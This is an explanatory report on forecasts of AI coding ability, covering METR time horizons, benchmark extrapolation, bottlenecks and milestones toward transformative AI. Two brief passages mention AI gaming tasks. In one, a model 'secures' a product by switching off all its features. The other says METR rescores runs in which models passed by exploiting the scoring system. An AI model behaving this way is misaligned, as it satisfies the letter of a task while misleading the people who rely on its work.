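# Forecasts of AI coding ability, and whether coding gains lead to transformative AI

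## What is being forecast, and why coding is the test case

AI systems that write computer programs have improved fast since about 2020, and a small field of forecasters now tries to predict how far they will improve. Most of these forecasters focus on when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and whether the world will then have AI that changes it about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or just a very good programming tool.

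How good AI will get at coding is a separate question from whether coding gains will lead to transformative AI, though people often treat a chart of progress in software as a forecast of both. Someone can expect AI to take over all of Anthropic's coding next year and still doubt that much would change outside the software business as a result.

### From code completion to agents

In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model trained on public code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, built it into an editor plug-in that suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Birgitta Böckeler (2025), in *From autocomplete to agents*, put the size of each suggestion at less than about one method, which is a named block of a program. Chat windows followed, then assistants that could search a whole codebase, then agents. An agent is a language model in a loop. It edits files, runs the program,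 reads the error messages and tries again until the program works or the agent stops.

Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, use different measures of how long an agent can usefully work by itself. Anthropic counted hours on the AI's clock. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2023 Anthropic's model Claude was a chatbot that could not look anything up on the internet. By late 2025 Anthropic was reporting more than 30 hours of unaided work on a single chat application. METR's measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Deni Ellis Béchard, writing in Scientific American, gives a few minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model of November 2025. These figures are far lower than Anthropic's but don't conflict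 with them, because the two organizations measured different things.

Many programmers date the real change to that same month, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025. Tornhill is an enthusiast, but there were soon finished projects to cite as well. Martin Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) describes a group that built a working imitation of an existing COBOL compiler, 70,000 lines long, in three days. The group could in effect check its work against the old compiler, and Fowler adds that good regression tests, which check that new code behaves like the old, are extremely valuable in this kind of job.

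By late 2026, AI coding ability is real but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company finish, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, which is low for ordinary software engineering at a company with strong reasons to automate it. The programmer Simon Willison relays a team's story that GPT-6 Astra, when asked to apply the fixes from a security review, secured the product by switching off all its features.

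Catching that sort of thing is now a large part of the job. Fowler summarises research by Annie Vella on 158 professional software engineers, whose effort had moved from creating code toward what she calls supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. An AI that did "all the coding" would have to do this supervisory work too.

### The milestones

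Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called AI 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an *automated coder* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a more exact version. An AI qualifies if an AI company, as it was at the end of 2025, could use it to move as fast without any human coders as it would with them and no AI. The company would devote 5% of its computing power to the AI.

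This milestone is weaker than it sounds, because AI may be worth as much to a company as its whole coding staff well before the staff has nothing to add. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. The question covered whole teams, not just software engineers, so it is a loose gauge, but the answer suggests that OpenAI is partway to the milestone.

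AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses an older and much more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the company's best engineer at 30 times the speed. Because the two milestones differ so much, a forecast date for one can't be used as a date for the other.

Both definitions leave out research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running and at interpreting their results. A *superhuman AI researcher* has this skill. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. An automated coder can fall far short of that, because it might be able to implement any experiment overnight but be unable to choose which one to run.

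Forecasters disagree about how large the gap is between coding ability and research taste. The *Timelines Forecast* does not require a superhuman coder to have research taste, but two of its authors expected the first one to have at least as much as the median researcher at a leading company. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) goes further and treats taste and software engineering as a single skill, which simplifies the model but assumes there is no gap between them.

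*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term. Its milestone is an AI that could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

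A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily pass that test. Designing better training runs is one job among many, and an AI could master it and still do a tax audit badly. It might not stay that narrow for long, though. It could train an AI to do tax audits, and AI research itself draws on other skills, since improving how a model writes requires some judgment about writing. The AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

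*Transformative AI* differs from the other three because it is an effect on the world. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, an influential early attempt to date it, required an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's. No level of ability guarantees such an impact. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. A company could have AGI running in its data centres while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before because they lacked robots or permission to use it.

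The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. That seems doubtful because, according to the AI Futures Project, the survey asked about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which describes what machines can do. The 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the time an economy takes to adopt technology.

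### Coding as a sample and coding as an input

The automated coder would matter to people outside the software business for two separate reasons. Much of the argument over coding forecasts comes from people who have different reasons in mind.

One reason to use coding as the test case is that it is a sample of general ability. Writing software takes planning, careful reading, and sticking to a goal through hours of small failures. A system that gets better at this is probably getting better at other work that needs the same skills, such as drafting contracts or analysing accounts. On this view, a rising coding score is evidence of growing general ability, and would be just as useful to forecasters if every AI company banned its staff from using coding agents.

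The other reason is that AI companies build AI by writing software, so automating coding speeds up AI research. *Technical primer*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, and the research produces better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that can do every task in AI research and development. Such a system could matter enormously even if it were useless at legal work or accounting, because it might build a successor that was good at them.

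The two arguments can fail for different reasons. Coding is a bad sample if it is an unusual kind of work, and better coding does little to speed up AI research if something else is holding that research back. The same fact can weaken one argument without affecting the other. For example, if AI companies got most of their recent gains by training models on programming problems that a computer can mark, coding scores would be a poor guide to progress in law, but AI research would still speed up.

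There is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

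### What faster coding can and cannot speed up

The standard objection to treating coding as an input is arithmetical. It goes by the name of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computer hardware in 1967. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to how much of the job that part takes up. If coding takes a fraction *p* of a researcher's time and AI makes coding *s* times faster, the researcher's whole output rises by a factor of

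$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A project might take eight hours, four of coding and four of other work, such as reading, meetings and interpreting results. If coding becomes four times faster, it takes one hour and the whole project takes five, a speed-up of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so output could at most double.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 4x faster | Coding 10x faster | Coding infinitely fast |
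|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 3.6x | 5x |

So a large improvement in coding can produce only a modest one in research. Each further speedup in coding also helps less. In the eight-hour example, once coding is four times faster, it takes up only a fifth of the new total time, so speeding it up again saves less time.

The law holds only if nothing else changes, which can be checked against reported code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship 8x as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader pointed out that under a strict bottleneck, if work other than coding used to take half the time, total code output could at most double. An eightfold increase would require coding to have filled at least 87.5% of the working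 day. It's more likely that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, which the rule doesn't account for. In the same discussion, someone describes a product team that now tests more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Code output can then rise eightfold while useful results rise by much less. AI may also have sped up some of the other work, which would raise the limit on total output.

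Computing power is a further constraint. A researcher whose code is ready in a minute still has to wait for the experiment to run, and the company has a limited number of chips. For this reason, further gains in coding matter less and less in the AI Futures Project's model. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, still expects that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could partly get around this limit by moving toward research that needs more labour and fewer chips.

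So it matters whether a "2x" refers to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work, or to the *AI research speed-up*, the factor by which it speeds up AI progress as a whole. The second will usually be smaller because chips are scarce. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there by 1.7x, which they stress is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7x as productive.

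### Why forecasters chose coding

Forecasters need something they can measure, and code is unusually easy to check because it can be run and tested. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR's long tasks focus on software because success is clear and agents can verify their own work as they go. Such checks also help agents improve a program. Willison observes that once an agent has a script that measures speed, it can act on the instruction "make it faster".

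Data are plentiful too, because programmers have put huge amounts of code on the public internet, along with its revision history. AI companies also use their own coding tools heavily, so they can observe the effect on their own research. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices.

However, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that relying on tasks a machine can mark skews the tests toward clear-cut problems and away from messy real work, even within computer science. If he is right, the scores overstate what AI can do even in an ordinary software job, leaving aside fields such as law or medicine.

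## Benchmark trends and how they are extrapolated

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to successive AI models. The obvious way to forecast from it is to plot the best score against the date and extend the line. With coding benchmarks, this works for two or three years at most, because the line soon reaches the maximum score of 100%.

### Why percentage scores run out

OpenAI published HumanEval together with Codex in July 2021. It consists of 164 short Python problems, each with a description of a function and some tests that the function must pass. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex solved 29% at the first attempt, and GPT-4 solved 67% in March 2023. A straight line through the Codex and GPT-4 scores rises by about 1.9 points a month. It gives 96% for June 2024, close to the 92% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored that month, but by September 2024 it is above 100%. Models kept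 improving after that, but their HumanEval scores could barely rise because they already solved nearly all the problems.

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in October 2023, was much harder. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from popular open-source Python projects, and the AI has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 2% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 of the problems, and most later scores refer to that version. The best score was about 64% when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and 75% that August, according to Aaron Staley in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.5 passed 80% in November 2025, about two years after SWE-bench's release.

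Staley argued that real progress was behind schedule because AI 2027 had projected 85% by the end of August. But a ten-point gap is hard to interpret near the top of a benchmark's scale. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly while the benchmark is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again. On a standard S-curve, going from 75% to 85% takes about as much improvement as going from 50% to 65%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the curve may also level off below 100% because some benchmark problems contain errors. If a score stalls at 90%, a forecaster can't easily tell whether progress has slowed or models have solved all the valid problems.

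### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon partly because task length, unlike a benchmark score, has no upper limit. Agents also seemed to fail more from losing track over many steps than from lacking the skill for any single step. Task length predicted success well. Models from early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely completed those that took more than about four hours.

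The first step is to collect tasks of very different lengths. GPT-2 (2019) could barely produce a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs, and no existing benchmark covered both. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 small steps from software work that each take a person one to 30 seconds. The other two, HCAST and RE-Bench, contain longer problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

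METR then times people doing the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.

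Then the model attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. It works as an agent, with limits on time and text. METR's staff look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring system, and rescore them where necessary. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The result is a success rate for every task, and METR fits a curve to these rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log h - \log t)}}$$

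*t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

For example, METR first put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at two hours and 17 minutes for 50% success and, as tdo noted, 25 minutes for 80%. These two horizons determine the curve, with *b* at about 0.8 if the logarithms are natural. The curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one because the success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer.

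A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and a model's chances on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Several short, separate jobs also don't count as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

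METR does not publish a 99% horizon, though someone planning to leave an agent unsupervised might want one. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date, using only the models that were the best of their time, and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR also tried a straight line for *h* itself and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date, but both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. An S-curve would allow for a future slowdown, but the data contained no sign of one, and without that the curve could level off almost anywhere.

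### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year. METR also suggested that the doubling time may have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but it based this estimate on only six models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Because the change came from the tasks and not from new models, it shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are included. The new set did make estimates for recent models more precise, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimated lengths for the rest.

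The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting year. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start writing their own software instead of buying it, fitted METR's 1.1 data from 2023 onward. They got a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3x |
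| From 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10x |
| From 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17x |
| From 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 (Malo and colleagues) | 129 days | 7x |
| November 2026 update, old and new tasks | about 3.6 months | 10x |

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made the trend look even steeper. Ajeya Cotra had made her forecasts for the year a month earlier, when the record was Opus 4.5 at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she had raised her median guess to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated it at about 12 hours. The seven-month doubling trend would have predicted only about six and a half.

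Most people, including METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from five to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Fitting the curve requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. With few failures among the hardest tasks, METR could set a fairly good lower bound on the length of task Opus 4.6 could handle, but could not tell where it would start to fail. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

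Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR began to warn that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was above that limit, at 17.4 hours.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measured models on both new and old tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the two sets. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the earlier set, and others are more open-ended. The fast trend held with these harder tasks included, which makes Lee's statistical artefact a less likely explanation. The new doubling time is about half the original seven months, so forecasts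 based on the two rates differ greatly within a few years.

The results were much weaker on tasks that required judgement and gave the AI no quick way to check its work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

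Designing evaluations is part of METR's own work and close to what an AI company's researchers do, so the complete failure matters. But forecasters can't extrapolate from it. GPT-3 also scored zero on HumanEval, and nobody could have told from that whether success was one year away or ten. METR would need partial successes from several generations of models to estimate a trend for this kind of work.

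Tasks that cost a lot of money to attempt are another weak area. In July 2026 METR proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which was based on a public contest in training a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed.

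Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000 per run to improve on a March 2026 contest entry. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. The newer models did better than the older ones, but the results come from a single contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

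### From 12 hours to a work month

Extrapolating a time horizon takes one formula. The number of doublings between the current horizon and a target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, and the wait is that number times the doubling time:

$$\text{months} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

A common target is a time horizon of one work month, about 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching the target requires a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. That would take almost 27 months, until spring 2028, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or under 14 months, until spring 2027, if it doubles every 3.6 months.

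That treats 12 hours as exact, although METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to a work month | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | end of 2028 | summer 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | mid-2026 |

The dates run from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, and the two earliest have already passed. The estimate for Mythos Preview gives some reason to doubt the bottom row. If Opus 4.6 had really been at 66 hours, a stronger model from the same company two months later should have come out well above 17 hours. But this evidence is weak because the test set could not measure either value reliably.

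For targets years away, the doubling time matters more than the starting point, because an error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates more. Opus 4.6 was 7.4 doublings short of a work year of 2,000 hours, so the two rates give spring 2028 and spring 2030 for that target, twice the gap they give for a work month.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that changes every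 horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task, for example because METR had hired better programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data from METR.

Forecasters also have to choose whether to start from the latest model or from the fitted line. Malo and colleagues start from the line and leave out models with horizons above 16 hours. With their 129-day doubling time, they forecast a horizon of one work month around September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Starting from Opus 4.6 at the same rate gives June 2027, three months earlier, because Opus 4.6 lies above the line. METR could not tell at the time whether that was a real jump or a lucky measurement.

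The projected dates are later if agents must succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. Closing that gap takes nine months at the fast rate and 17 months at the slow one. Malo and colleagues extrapolate that the 80% horizon will reach one work month between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on whether they use the trend since 2023 or the one since 2019. They describe all these dates as extrapolations of a benchmark, not forecasts of when agents will be able to build and maintain whole products.

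### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capabilities index gives forecasters a second long trend, which does not depend on METR's tasks. The index links benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark. The old and new models can then be compared through the middle one, even though they were never tested on the same questions.

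Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The values of *C*, *D* and α are chosen together to match all the scores as closely as possible. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

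This solves the problem with HumanEval, because *C* can keep rising on harder benchmarks after models reach the top of an easier one. For the leading models, *C* rose in roughly a straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's progress is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates and assumes no rate of improvement, so the straight line comes from the data.

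Extending the line from October 2025 to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4. The number means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues translated it into a time horizon. They compared models that had both a capability score and a METR measurement and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises in step with *C*:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. For October 2028, the paper forecasts 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks rather than working weeks, because a capability of 4.4 converts to about 1,900 hours, close to a full work year. The conversion is very sensitive to *C*, with each added 0.1 lengthening the horizon by 45%. METR's own trends, extended from Opus 4.6, bracket the 17-week forecast. They give about 285 hours for October 2028 if the horizon doubles every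 seven months and about 5,700 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The index gives only partly independent support for those horizons, because the translation used METR's data. Still, it shows that performance on a broad collection of tests, many of them about mathematics or general knowledge, has moved together with the length of software tasks that models can complete. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, although it is a coding test, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average.

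The index is also limited because it reduces every model to one number. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, and worse on a test involving images, than expected from their overall scores. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index may therefore rank models from different companies in the wrong order for someone who cares only about coding.

Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models too new for METR's older test set. A high rank does not guarantee good work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own office. Naam objects in particular to converting index scores into time horizons, because the resulting horizons are far longer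 than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

### Testing old trends on later models

A trend line that fits past data well can still predict badly, so a better test is to fit the line without the most recent data and then compare its predictions with what happened. Malo and colleagues did this with METR's horizons. Using only leading models from before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, they predicted the horizons of the eight leading models that followed.

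All eight models had longer horizons than the trend line predicted. The median model's measured horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one. If horizons doubled every seven months under the older trend, that is almost two doublings, so the typical model arrived about 13 months early. Someone who extrapolated the trend in early 2025 would have correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially but underestimated how fast.

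The eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence against the trend than eight independent misses would be. Each new model builds on earlier ones, so a single change of pace in 2024 or early 2025 would put all eight above the trend line. The test shows that the trend changed once, but not how often such trends change or whether the next change will be upward.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on the capabilities index and found a smaller error. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because it fell just before OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later set a new record on the index was a reasoning model. When they used an algorithm to locate a bend in the trend, it placed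 the bend in April 2024, with progress nearly twice as fast afterwards. However, the same procedure also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Both tests cover the same period, so they measure one surprise on two scales. There may have been another since. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was a factor of 1.9 on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A trend line fitted to Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2025 would again have underestimated later progress.

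Some forecasters expect the trend's next change to be a slowdown. The essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the 1.1 data as tenfold growth a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. That use can grow very fast while it is a small share of a company's total computing power, but once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's November 2026 figure was still close to tenfold growth a year, but a recent slowdown would take a while to show up in a line fitted to several years of models.

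## Do the benchmark trends measure the right thing?

Anyone who extends METR's line assumes that a longer time horizon means a more capable AI, and that success on METR's tasks means success in ordinary programming work. Critics have attacked both assumptions since the chart came out in March 2025, and METR's own staff have published some of the most useful objections.

### Equal steps on the chart

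METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether both rises require the same improvement in the AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, a technique from school examinations. Like the capabilities index, it estimates ability and difficulty together, but it estimates the difficulty of single tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

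METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend and found it nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI than one that takes three. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. The models that crossed the flat stretch were released in 2023 and 2024. Lee gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1.

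The bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

The finding does little to undermine the trend itself. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the result to fit METR's chart. Their points matched METR's almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight line runs through the flat stretch, so its chart is a good record of ability even where the labels in minutes are inaccurate.

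The labels matter more for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, where METR's older tasks end. If difficulty rises steeply between a work week and a work month, a forecast date for a one-month horizon will be too early even if ability keeps improving steadily. If difficulty levels off again there, the date will be too late.

The shape of the growth curve is uncertain too. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. A steady exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, a curve with accelerating growth reached it in November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but when Moss added the older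 models, the curves still fitted about equally well.

### Why the newest models are hard to place

METR works out its margin of error by recalculating a model's horizon many times, each time on a random draw from its tasks. The results can vary widely because METR estimates that only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. One draw may include several long tasks that the model failed, and the next may include none, which gives a much longer horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours.

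Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take the time off work.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable alternatives, and most of them lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6.

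| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will pass very short tasks almost every time. When Opus 4.6 fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

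The correction for human times accounts for errors in the timings. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the estimated horizons of models near the top of the range. Barry stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

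All these figures fall inside METR's published interval of about five to 66 hours. Halving one model's horizon delays a forecast by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or seven months, depending on which of METR's two growth rates applies. The greater concern is that the corrections mostly affect the newest models. Errors in the human times made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, so they could have created some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues eases that concern, since growth was still fast after METR added much longer tasks.

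### What 50% success means

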